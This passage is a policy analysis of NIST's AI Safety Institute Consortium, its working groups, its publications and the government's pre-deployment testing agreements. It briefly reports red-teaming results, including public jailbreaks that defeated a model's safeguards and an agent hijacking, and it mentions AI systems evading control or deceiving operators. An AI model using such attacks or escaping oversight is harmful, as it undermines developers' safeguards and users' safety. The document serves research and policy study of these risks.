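Members do vote in many of the private bodies that write technical standards. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last revised Circular A-119, the federal policy on standards, in 2016. To count as a "voluntary consensus standards body" under the circular, an organization must be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates its decisions (OMB, 2020). It must also follow due process, offer appeals and work by consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

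NIST runs votes of this kind itself. Its Information Technology Laboratory has been accredited since 1984 to develop American National Standards. The laboratory's current rules, *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), are written mainly for biometrics, such as fingerprint systems. They replaced a 2022 edition, so some details may have differed when NIST founded the consortium.

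The laboratory first draws up a list of organizations that the standard would directly affect and that want to take part. Each declares an interest category, such as vendor or researcher, and receives the full text with a ballot. Members have 30 days to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and a no vote counts only if it comes with reasons. To pass, a standard needs the support of a majority of the list and two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions and invalid ballots.

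| | The consortium under the 2023 agreement | NIST's procedures for voted standards |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Consortium manager | Vote of the members, then approval by the American National Standards Institute |
| Balance | Depended on who applied and whom NIST chose | NIST must seek other members if one category exceeds half |
| Objections | Manager could accept or reject them | NIST must try to resolve them and reply in writing with reasons |
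| Appeals | Manager had final authority | Panel of three people outside the dispute, for procedural complaints |
| Openness | Confidential until NIST published | Public comment, with members' affiliations and categories available on request |

Votes alone would have given the catastrophic-risk organizations little power. If all 222 organizations on the February list had voted under these rules, a text would have needed 148 votes to pass, and 75 votes against would have blocked it. The 132 industry members could not have passed a text alone, but they could have blocked one. The other 90 members could also have blocked a text by voting together, though hospitals, think tanks and AI evaluators would rarely have shared an objection. Neither the nine catastrophic-risk organizations nor the 17 on the wide count could have blocked a text without many allies.

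The balance rule might not have helped them much either. Industry made up 59 percent of the members, but NIST's biometric rules put companies that sell systems in a different category from organizations that use them. A similar division would have separated the 18 AI developers from most of the 100 other companies, leaving each category below half. NIST can also go ahead with a category that is too large if at least two attempts to recruit members from other categories fail.

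The rules on objections would have been more useful to a small group. In the example above, the evaluation group could have voted no and explained that counting only complete runs would hide early progress. NIST would have had to try to resolve the objection and answer it in writing. If the disagreement remained, it would have had to send the objection to all the voting members, who would have had 30 days to change their votes. The developer's side would probably still have won, but every member would have seen the argument before the final count.

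Giving members a vote doesn't make up for a shortage of money or staff. OMB warns that fees and ways of participating can make it harder for public interest groups and small companies to take part. Under NIST's procedures, an organization that misses two ballots in a row loses its vote, which would be more likely to happen to a group with one overworked researcher than to a company with a standards department.

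### Why an agency might prefer to avoid votes

According to OMB, government representatives in a standards body should take part on an equal basis with other members and may vote, so the others can reject a text that an agency supports. This would have been awkward for NIST, because Biden had ordered it to produce particular guidelines. If the members had rejected a section on dangerous capabilities, NIST would still have had to deliver one and answer for the result.

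Time was another reason. When the consortium began its work in January 2024, fewer than 200 days remained before the executive order's deadline. Under the voting procedures, finding interested members takes at least 30 days. Public comment takes at least another 45 days for a document available electronically, though the ballot can run at the same time. Sending out unresolved objections adds 30 more, bringing the minimum to 105 days, not counting the time needed to write the text. An appeal could take another three months.

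Votes might also have brought the consortium under the law on federal advisory committees. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025) generally counts a group as an advisory committee if an agency sets it up to obtain its collective advice, but not if the people attending give only individual advice or exchange facts with officials. These rules are newer than the agreement, but the basic distinction is old. A consortium that voted on recommendations would have looked more like an advisory committee than one in which each member offered comments and a NIST official decided. This may have influenced the design, but that is an inference, since NIST did not announce it as a reason.

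An agency that sets up an advisory committee has to justify it in writing, publish a notice, file a charter before the first meeting and consider how to make the membership fairly balanced. It must also be as open as it can about the committee's activities and materials. Such a committee normally ends after two years unless the agency renews it, so as an advisory committee the consortium would have come up for renewal around the beginning of 2026. These requirements would have given NIST more work when it already had too much. Some members might still have welcomed them, because a privacy or AI safety group that thought companies had too many seats could have cited the rule on balance.

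Because members had no vote, NIST could also adopt a well-designed but unpopular test that might never have won the support of two-thirds of them. The weakness was that so much depended on one official and on whoever gave that official instructions. NIST's decision would also not always be final. The first task in the founding notice was to help industry standards evolve, and under Circular A-119 federal agencies should generally use voluntary consensus standards rather than their own. A company that lost an argument in the consortium could raise it again in a private standards committee, where it might have a vote.

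## The five working groups and what they produced

In 2024, NIST divided the consortium's work among five working groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. It chose these after its November 2023 workshop, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The arrangement suited catastrophic-risk organizations, since three of the five groups dealt with dangers they worked on. It is much harder to show that the groups affected what NIST published.

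### What each group was supposed to do

NIST set out the groups' tasks in a research plan of December 2023. Most of them came from Biden's executive order.

| Working group | Main task | Catastrophic risks it covered by name |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Help write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework and put the framework into practice | None |
| Synthetic content | Find ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-made content | None |
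| Capability evaluations | Write guidance and benchmarks for testing abilities that could cause harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; autonomous replication |
| Red-teaming | Write guidelines for developers on attacking their own systems to find weaknesses | Dual-use foundation models |
| Safety and security | Develop guidelines for keeping powerful models safe and secure | Dual-use foundation models |

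The capability evaluations group had the closest connection to catastrophic risk. NIST included autonomous replication in the group's task, having left it out of the nine tasks in its founding notice. This was the closest the plan came to addressing loss of human control, apart from its use of the term "dual-use foundation model", which Biden had defined partly by a model's ability to escape control.

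Capability evaluation, red-teaming, and safety and security overlap a good deal. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators would test what information it could provide and whether a beginner could use it. Red-teamers would test whether a determined user could get past the model's refusals. The safety and security group would then consider how the developer should respond, such as by restricting who can use the model or protecting its files from theft. Someone who works on one of these questions needs to know about the other two, which may be why Apollo Research planned to join all three groups.

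At the November workshop, NIST had also put post-release monitoring under capability evaluation. Unlike red-teaming, monitoring did not get its own group in the final plan.

The loss of the proposed group on society and technology may have been a smaller defeat for the rights and labor groups than the name suggests. In the slide deck they shared with Tabassi and Taylor, Kamie Roberts and Reva Schwartz of NIST gave the group only two subjects, standards and putting the risk framework into practice, and did not mention discrimination, work or privacy under that heading. NIST then made putting the framework into practice an aim of the whole consortium, so the rights groups mainly lost an obvious working group to join.

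### Who led the groups and how they worked

NIST does not seem to have published who led the working groups, who sat on the steering committees or when any meetings took place. Tabassi's slides of June 2024 list the five groups on one page and, on the pages after it, two teams of NIST staff and associates, one under Reva Schwartz and the other under Yooyoung Lee. These teams more likely ran NIST's own testing programs than the working groups, since Tabassi did not label Schwartz and Lee as working group leaders and there are only two teams for five groups.

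On 15 April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers used the Freedom of Information Act to ask NIST for the agendas and minutes of every consortium meeting held or scheduled so far, including those of the steering committee and working groups. The correspondence, posted as *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024), shows that NIST sent him some documents as an interim response and later sent another letter. The request is marked as completed. The correspondence doesn't indicate what the documents contained, and no published account of the meetings seems to draw on them. They are probably the place to start for anyone who wants to know who ran the groups.

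Members could not fill this gap, because the agreement they signed made the work confidential until NIST published it. Their public accounts are short and are mostly about joining the consortium.

The most informative source is an early interview with Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force who represented the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines. She told Federal News Network that the work was just starting and that she expected most of it to happen online, with members exchanging ideas in a Slack channel. Working online would have helped small organizations outside Washington by letting them take part without traveling, but a busy channel would still have favored members with staff to spare.

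Endsley also described findings from her field that her society wanted NIST to consider. When an AI system gives a wrong recommendation before a person has decided, the person does worse than with no help at all. A system that waits until the end and asks whether the person has considered other possibilities can improve the decision. This is useful, specific advice on how to deploy AI, but none of the five groups was an obvious place for it after NIST had dropped society and technology.

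Other members said less about the work. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for the LF AI & Data Foundation, said their community contributed "to the discussion and planned deliverables" in all five groups, but did not say what the deliverables were. In comments Werner reported in December 2024, Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the auditing firm BABL AI praised the consortium as "a persistent space for outside organizations to collaborate" on evaluation and safety. He also said it was hard to converge on effective practices for general-purpose models, which suggests that members had not yet done so.

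These accounts come from a professional society, an open-source foundation and a company that sells AI audits. None comes from a catastrophic-risk organization. Apollo Research's statement, the most detailed of any member's, described what Apollo planned to do, not what happened after it joined.

The consortium also had at least one smaller body, a task group on chemical and biological security. It is not among the research plan's five groups or on Tabassi's list, and is known mainly because NIST announced in 2026 that it was restarting it. Its existence suggests that some of the members most worried about weapons worked in a narrower setting than a general group on capabilities. A smaller group would have made sense, since members might hesitate to discuss the subject freely in front of 200 organizations.

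### The plenary of December 2024

In December 2024 the members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland, to review the year's work and plan research for 2025. The meeting was open only to members, some of whom took part remotely. NIST later published a short account of the meeting, which is the best available evidence of what the groups had been doing.

NIST gave three examples of presentations by consortium members, one each on reporting, chemical and biological misuse, and safeguards. It did not name the speakers, and there may have been other presentations.

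The presentation on reporting was about a "voluntary reporting template" for the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had published in July as a companion to its risk framework. Organizations could use the template to share how they manage the risks in the profile. If many companies filled it in, a customer could compare two suppliers of AI systems, or notice that one of them had left the section on biological weapons blank. Because the template was voluntary, NIST could do nothing if a company with poor answers declined to fill it in.

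The work on chemical and biological misuse was closer to the concerns of groups such as SecureBio. Members presented conclusions on how to assess what a model can do, how to model threats, and how to design evaluations. Threat modeling means working out who might try to cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. It has to come before testing, because a test is only informative if it measures something that would help an attacker. For example, a model's high score on a written biology exam might mean an attack is more likely if the main obstacle to making a pathogen is finding and understanding the literature, but not necessarily if the obstacle is laboratory skill.

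At the time, the AI Safety Institute was also asking the public about AI trained for work in chemistry and biology. Its October 2024 request for information, Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), gave protein design tools, viral vector design tools and automated experimental platforms as examples. The request complemented the members' presentation, which was about foundation models in general. It also let biosecurity experts outside the consortium reach the same officials by letter.

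The third presentation dealt with safeguards against deliberate misuse, particularly for models "deployed as a service". A company that offers a model this way runs it on its own computers, so it can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It loses most of these options when it releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, because users can then run their own copies and train them to stop refusing requests. NIST did not say whether the members had also discussed open-weight models, although several consortium members, including Meta, released such models.

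Two of the three presentations therefore addressed dangers on Biden's list, and catastrophic-risk organizations had reason to be pleased with that, but both were about people misusing AI. In its account of the meeting, NIST did not mention autonomous replication or AI systems that deceive their operators. Members may have worked on these subjects without presenting them, but there is no public sign that they did.

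### Who wrote the Generative AI Profile

The first working group's main task was to help with the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), so that publication is the most likely to show the consortium's influence. The profile, published in 2024, accompanies NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

In the acknowledgments, NIST thanks "the community", eight named staff members and guest researchers, and its Generative AI Public Working Group. It does not thank the consortium, which it mentions only in a standard paragraph about the agency's work on AI.

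The public working group was older than the consortium's group on generative AI and separate from it, though the two are easy to confuse. NIST launched the public group in June 2023, four months before Biden signed his order. Its volunteers had technical expertise, came from the public and private sectors, and worked together in an online workspace. Taylor wrote in his slides for the November workshop that NIST's experience with the public group had driven the consortium's approach.

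The public working group also had a large effect on the profile's contents. It concentrated on four subjects: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST wrote that the profile's recommended actions mainly address those four because the group had chosen them, and it linked the profile to the group's work again on a separate page about the order. Much of the profile's scope was probably fixed by January 2024, when the consortium started. NIST released a draft on 29 April, less than four months later.

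Consortium members may have influenced the final version. Some may have belonged to both groups, and "the community" could include almost anyone. The final version came out three months after the draft, which left time for comments in a Slack channel. But the credits don't show which sentences, if any, the consortium contributed.

Endsley's interview illustrates the difficulty. The profile lists "Human-AI Configuration" as a risk, which includes people relying too much on AI systems and trusting automated advice when they should not. This is close to what she said her society would contribute. However, many researchers already knew about these problems, and she gave the interview when the consortium's work was only beginning. NIST could have got the idea from the public working group, its own staff or the published literature.

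Tabassi wrote in her slides that the consortium's working groups "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the executive order, which sounds more like carrying on NIST's work than writing the original documents. The reporting template fits this description. NIST published the profile with the public group's help, and consortium members then worked on the template, a form to help organizations use the profile.

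### What the profile left out

NIST listed 12 risks in the profile in alphabetical order, so help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes first. Cyberattacks appear under information security. The other ten include invented facts, bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Autonomous replication and loss of human control are not on the list.

This followed from a rule NIST stated near the beginning, which was to consider only risks that already had empirical evidence and to leave out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. Future editions might add other risks.

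The rule has some merit. NIST is a measurement agency, and it would struggle to tell a hospital or a bank how to measure a danger that nobody had observed. Most users of the profile were also not building the most advanced models, and a long discussion of AI escaping human control might have convinced some of them that the whole document was irrelevant to their business.

From the point of view of an organization focused on catastrophic risk, though, the rule excludes the cases where early guidance would be most valuable. NIST itself defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so a severe danger can deserve attention even if it is unlikely or uncertain. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when chatbots invent facts, since one such mistake rarely does irreversible harm, but it is a worse policy for an AI system that might copy itself beyond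 its developers' reach.

NIST also left these dangers out in less noticeable ways. In a footnote, it suggested sorting its 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse and wider social risks, partly following an interim scientific report that the British government had commissioned. The British report counted loss of control as a malfunction, but NIST left it out of that category, which contains problems such as invented facts and bias.

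Another footnote gives Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops before the part about dangerous abilities. The shortened definition describes any large, general-purpose AI model. NIST may have cut it to save space, but the missing words explained why Biden had wanted a separate category.

NIST wrote that, according to recent research, language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what they could find with a search engine, and it linked to studies by OpenAI and RAND, both consortium members. This is the clearest case of members' work affecting the text, but the studies were public, so NIST could have used them without the consortium. NIST added that specialized design tools might eventually help people create new harmful agents, and it recommended monitoring both these tools and language models.

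### Comments on the draft profile

Anyone could comment on the April draft until 2 June 2024, and some consortium members did. SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, had joined the consortium in February but still sent a formal letter to the public docket about the profile and NIST's plan for international standards (SIIA, 2024). Members confident of getting their way inside the consortium would have had less reason to write. A public letter also leaves a record that an association can show to the companies that pay its fees.

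The main visible change between the April draft and the final version was length. Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* counted more than 400 suggested actions in the draft. The final version has just over 200, a figure that also appears in an unsigned web summary titled *NIST*. Both versions list 12 risks.

Companies would have welcomed a shorter list, since they would have to work through it, but that does not mean they were responsible for the cut. A voluntary document with 400 recommendations is hard for anyone to use, and NIST's editors could have seen that themselves. Merging two similar actions would also lower the count without removing any advice.

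One critic thought NIST was not worried enough about weapons. *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with catastrophic risk write, objects to the draft's use of the RAND study. It says RAND's reassuring result applied only to models that people reach through a company's interface, and might not hold for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. It also proposes more actions for NIST to recommend.

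NIST's final description of the risk does not mention this distinction. It does say that the findings apply to models "at the time these studies were conducted", which is a useful qualification but does not address open weights. The critic seems not to have persuaded NIST, though the post does not show whether NIST considered the objection.

### The guidance on misuse

None of the four drafts that NIST published in April was mainly about capability evaluation or red-teaming. Catastrophic-risk organizations had more reason to care about NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The AI Safety Institute released this document, its first draft, in July, on the day of the executive order's deadline.

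The institute released this draft under its own name and invited public comments by email. On its page about the order, NIST listed the misuse draft under its assignment on evaluation and red-teaming, and wrote that the Generative AI Public Working Group had supported that assignment. This credit is surprising because capability evaluations and red-teaming were two of the consortium's five subjects, and a reader would expect its members to have been more involved than volunteers who had started work on generative AI in 2023.

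NIST was most likely describing the whole assignment, which also included building places to test AI systems. Testing before release was one of the public group's four subjects, so the group could well have helped. But NIST again credited another body when it could have credited the consortium.

The think tank IAPS (2024) wrote to NIST in February, before any draft existed, asking it to treat threat modeling as essential and to use it in deciding which tests to develop. IAPS also wanted red-teamers to imitate skilled, persistent and well-funded attackers, since a test that covers only casual users may miss the people most capable of causing a catastrophe.

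IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* made two more requests that bear on small evaluation groups. It asked that outside evaluators have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly. It also recommended that NIST specify the results an evaluation should achieve and leave the technical methods open. Evaluation methods were changing quickly, so detailed instructions might have been out of date within a year.

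The July draft matched several of these ideas. The institute organized it around objectives for developers, starting with anticipating how someone might misuse a model. This is close to what IAPS had requested, both on threat modeling and on describing results instead of methods. But NIST commonly writes its guidance as a list of outcomes, as it did in the AI Risk Management Framework a year before IAPS's letter. Threat modeling is also standard practice in computer security. IAPS may have influenced the draft, or it may have asked for something NIST was going to do anyway.

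In January 2025 the institute published a second draft, which added material on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. It also covered open models and the responsibilities of companies other than the original developer in more detail. Groups worried about weapons could see the material on misuse and cyberattacks as progress. The other additions probably mattered more to companies, because a firm that releases its model's weights cannot follow advice that depends on controlling every copy, and a firm that builds on another company's model cannot redo all of that company's tests. None of these additions can be traced to the consortium.

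Loss of control again fared worst. In the second draft, NIST quoted Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model with his three examples of danger, the third of which was the evasion of human control. But NIST's web page on the order lists the third danger as helping "bad actors" conduct malicious activity deceptively. That describes people misusing a model they still control, rather than a model that might escape human control.

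NIST was open about the guidance's focus on misuse, which is in the title. Advice on misuse also helps somewhat against a model that acts on its own, because protecting the model's weights from thieves also makes it harder for the model to copy them out. But an organization such as Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive the people running them, would have found little on that subject in either of NIST's two most relevant publications.

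### The report on synthetic content

The consortium's synthetic content group covered the same subject as NIST AI 100-4, a report on ways to label AI-made content, trace its origin and detect it. NIST published a draft of the report in April 2024, along with the profile and two other documents, and took comments on all four until 2 June. It published the final version in November.

The consortium had even less time to work on synthetic content. Biden had given the Commerce Department 240 days to report to the White House on the subject, which put the deadline at 26 June, less than six months after the consortium began its work. The public working group had already made the origin of content one of its four subjects. It is unclear what the consortium's members added. They may have been more useful in the second half of the year, when NIST was turning the draft into a final report.

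Catastrophic-risk organizations had little at stake in this working group, the only one Apollo had decided not to join, because faked images have little to do with pandemics or AI systems that escape control. Companies that make image generators or sell detection software had a much stronger interest, as did news organizations and groups that work on elections or sexual abuse. If the consortium influenced the report at all, it was probably through these companies and groups.

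### The red-teaming exercise that NIST did not publish

In October 2024 NIST took part in a two-day exercise at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where researchers attacked several AI systems to find their weaknesses. WIRED reported in 2025 that the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST wrote up the results but never released them. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that the report was among several AI documents NIST held back for fear of a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

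The exercise tested the Generative AI Profile in practice, because the participants used its list of risks to decide what counted as a failure. Some of the categories proved too vague to apply. The consortium's groups on generative AI and red-teaming needed results like this, since a reporting template based on vague categories will produce answers that nobody can compare.

The consortium does not appear to have had a formal part in the exercise. NIST ran it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence through ARIA, a separate NIST program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. But several of the organizations involved were consortium members, including Humane Intelligence; Meta, whose Llama model was among the targets; and Robust Intelligence, which had supplied a system for blocking attacks on AI.

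Humane Intelligence also had a more direct connection to NIST through its co-founder, Rumman Chowdhury. Tabassi's June 2024 slides list her as an associate on the team led by Reva Schwartz, whom NIST thanked, among others, for work on the profile. Chowdhury could talk to the staff responsible for the guidance as a colleague, unlike most of the consortium's 280 members.

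## Agreements made outside the consortium

Several members of the consortium also dealt directly with the government, though most did not. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and METR, SecureBio and a few others had their own research agreements. Paul Christiano, who had started the evaluation project that became METR, took a job at the institute.

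### The testing agreements of 2024

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had been in the consortium since its launch, but membership did not oblige them to share models. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to work together to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

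Early access lets testers look for problems while the developer can still fix them. The agreements also let testers do things that ordinary customers may not. NIST (2026) wrote in a March briefing that the companies waived their terms of service so that government testers could try to break through a model's safeguards.

The companies got free testing by experts they could not easily hire, such as government specialists in weapons and intelligence. The two sides could also discuss the results in confidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important that pre-release testing "happens at the national level", SC Media reported. He did not explain why, but a developer would probably rather deal with one federal tester than with different demands from each state.

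### What the joint tests found

The American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The testers had access to the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release.

In hacking tests, the model solved 13 of the US institute's 40 public security challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. It did better at improving machine learning programs, averaging 57 percent on a scale where 100 percent was the best improvement people had achieved. The best comparison model scored 48 percent.

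In the US institute's biology tests, the model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks. When it could use bioinformatics software, it sometimes scored above them, so a test without the software would have underestimated what a user could do with the model. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, usually defeated the safeguards in the version that the US institute tested. The two institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

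In December the institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts at each, compared with 14 for the best comparison model. Specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

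The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so the testers rewrote their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. METR had raised a related issue in September in a public comment on the institute's misuse draft. It asked the institute to expand its guidance on capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test.

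Neither test determined whether a company could release its model. The institutes warned readers not to treat the o1 results as a sign that any system was safe or fit for release. If the testers had found something alarming, they could have told OpenAI, but the company would still have decided what to do.

The testing did change products, though. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI learned of two new vulnerabilities through its work with NIST. The company's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. At Anthropic, American and British testers found a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

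These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. But they describe specific flaws and repairs, and nobody has published anything comparable about the consortium's effect on a product or a NIST document.

### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the institute had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's instructions.

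By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could measure what a model could do without first overcoming its refusals. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

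Microsoft explained its reasons in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It wanted the government's national-security expertise, and it would work with NIST on shared data sets and methods for adversarial testing. NIST had founded the consortium partly to develop such methods, but Microsoft could now work on them directly with NIST's staff, without first having to persuade a working group.

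xAI had not signed up to help the institute when the other large developers did, as Fortune noted in 2025, and it is not on the first membership list. Missing the consortium's first year evidently did not stop it from getting a testing agreement.

The Commerce Department soon removed its announcement of the three agreements. Courtney Rozen of Reuters found on 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. The announcement is now back on NIST's website. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI should publish "what it’s testing for, not just who it’s testing with".

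### Separate research agreements

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST divided CAISI's partners into two groups. The first, made up of leading AI companies, the British institute and a federal purchasing agency, had agreements that provided privileged access to models. The second had research agreements like the consortium's CRADA, or a type of agreement that NIST abbreviated as DTA, which probably covers data transfers. NIST named METR, RAND, SecureBio, Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, then added the consortium's 290 or more members.

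NIST listed three benefits for this second group as a whole: access to private benchmarks, access to proprietary data on the spread of AI, and the ability to share benchmarks that CAISI had improved. It did not say which benefits came from METR's agreement and which came from membership. Most of these benefits went to CAISI, and NIST did not mention access to unreleased models.

METR got access to models from their developers. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) describes testing models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with those companies, typically before release. METR also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It would have had a good deal of influence without the consortium, but much of its work depended on companies' willingness to cooperate.

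The main advantage of a separate agreement was probably that a group could work with CAISI's staff on one project without involving hundreds of other members. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test shows why this could be useful. It has 322 questions on the practical problems of working with viruses, and its purpose is to show whether a model could help someone do dangerous work, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. If the answers to a test like this end up in a model's training data, a high score no longer means much. The authors of such a test might trust a few government scientists with it, but not a consortium that includes most of the companies whose models it measures. (The Forum, an association of those companies, helped support SecureBio's test.)

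In March 2026 CAISI also signed a very specific agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for organizations to compute securely on each other's data. They planned to study how to evaluate an AI system when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). If the research succeeds, a small evaluation group could run a secret test on a company's secret model without either having to give the other its files.

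Scale AI, a consortium member that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, had the most prominent role. In February 2025 it became the first outside company that the institute authorized to evaluate models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would design tests together, and developers could then have their models tested at Scale AI. The agreement was a valuable endorsement for a business that wanted to sell testing, but it was less useful for preventing catastrophes, since Scale AI's examples of test subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, and developers could choose not to show the government worrying results.

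Agreements with chosen partners can also look like favoritism. House Science Committee members had criticized research grants for which NIST had announced no competition, and VentureBeat reported that RAND might receive one of them. The consortium was less open to this charge because all members signed the same terms.

NIST also paid some outside experts through ordinary contracts instead of CRADAs. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had chosen it to develop benchmarks for models' chemical and biological abilities, with orders capped at $3 million. A contractor can hire people for such work, whereas a small nonprofit in the consortium had to donate its researchers' time.

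### Paul Christiano's appointment

In April 2024 Raimondo named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered training AI systems with human feedback.

A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to the related movements of effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists try to work out how to help others as much as possible, and longtermists give priority to the distant future. Many people in both movements worry about an AI catastrophe, and critics say this distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. One source also said the department had rushed the hiring.

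The evidence for a staff revolt was weak. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say that they worked at NIST. The worry is still plausible, because NIST's scientists were used to measuring things that already existed, and some may have doubted that the agency could study a future catastrophe the same way.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's order gave NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". But he also understood the staff's apprehension. He said that testing for "hypothetical risks" was new to NIST, and that the department's leaders had to make sure appointments stayed true to science. Raimondo defended her choices, saying that the institute needed top talent and had picked the best people in their fields,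 according to the article excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

Kaushik had the better argument about Christiano's qualifications. The broader objection, that NIST should concentrate on present harms, applied to Biden's order rather than to Christiano's appointment, because the order would have required work on weapons no matter who got the job.

As a senior employee, Christiano could influence the institute's tests from the inside, which no organization could do by joining the consortium. But he worked for the government, so METR and similar groups could expect him to understand their concerns but not to follow their instructions.

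This kind of influence can also end abruptly. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in spring 2026. Axios reported that officials pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The member agreement kept national-security testing of specific models out of the consortium. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce for that work, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute chaired the taskforce, which brought together the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

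TRAINS members develop tests, assess risks together and run red-teaming exercises. This work covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST did not list loss of human control, though its list was not meant to be complete.

No company or nonprofit belongs to the taskforce. Excluding them is easier to defend for nuclear weapons, where a good test question might itself be classified, than for AI agents that copy themselves or deceive their operators. Much of the expertise on such agents was at groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which could contribute only indirectly, for example if CAISI used one of their benchmarks. One of the taskforce's goals was to pass its findings to national-security agencies, so consortium members had no assurance of seeing them.

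Trump later gave the intelligence agencies a larger role in testing. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed in June 2026, the NSA's director sets a classified standard for models with advanced hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before the models go to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

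The White House completed the details of its voluntary hacking tests in August and planned to discuss them with AI companies (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The administration had still not published the testing framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

CAISI was also becoming less open and possibly less independent. By November it had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said it had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had also changed its name again, to one that includes "Super Intelligence".

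### How the routes compare

| Route | Who takes part | Access to models | Confidentiality | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | More than 280 organizations | None guaranteed | Members keep work confidential until NIST publishes it | Members advise on guidance; a NIST official decides |
| Testing agreements | Five AI developers and the government | Government testers get models before and after release | Testers can share results with the company in private | Companies fix flaws but still decide on release |
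| Research agreements | METR, RAND, SecureBio, Scale AI, universities and others | NIST lists none | Partners can share private benchmarks and data | Partners may supply tests that CAISI uses |
| Hiring | Individuals, such as Christiano | Possible through the center's own testing | Government rules apply | Staff help design tests, but officials can remove them |
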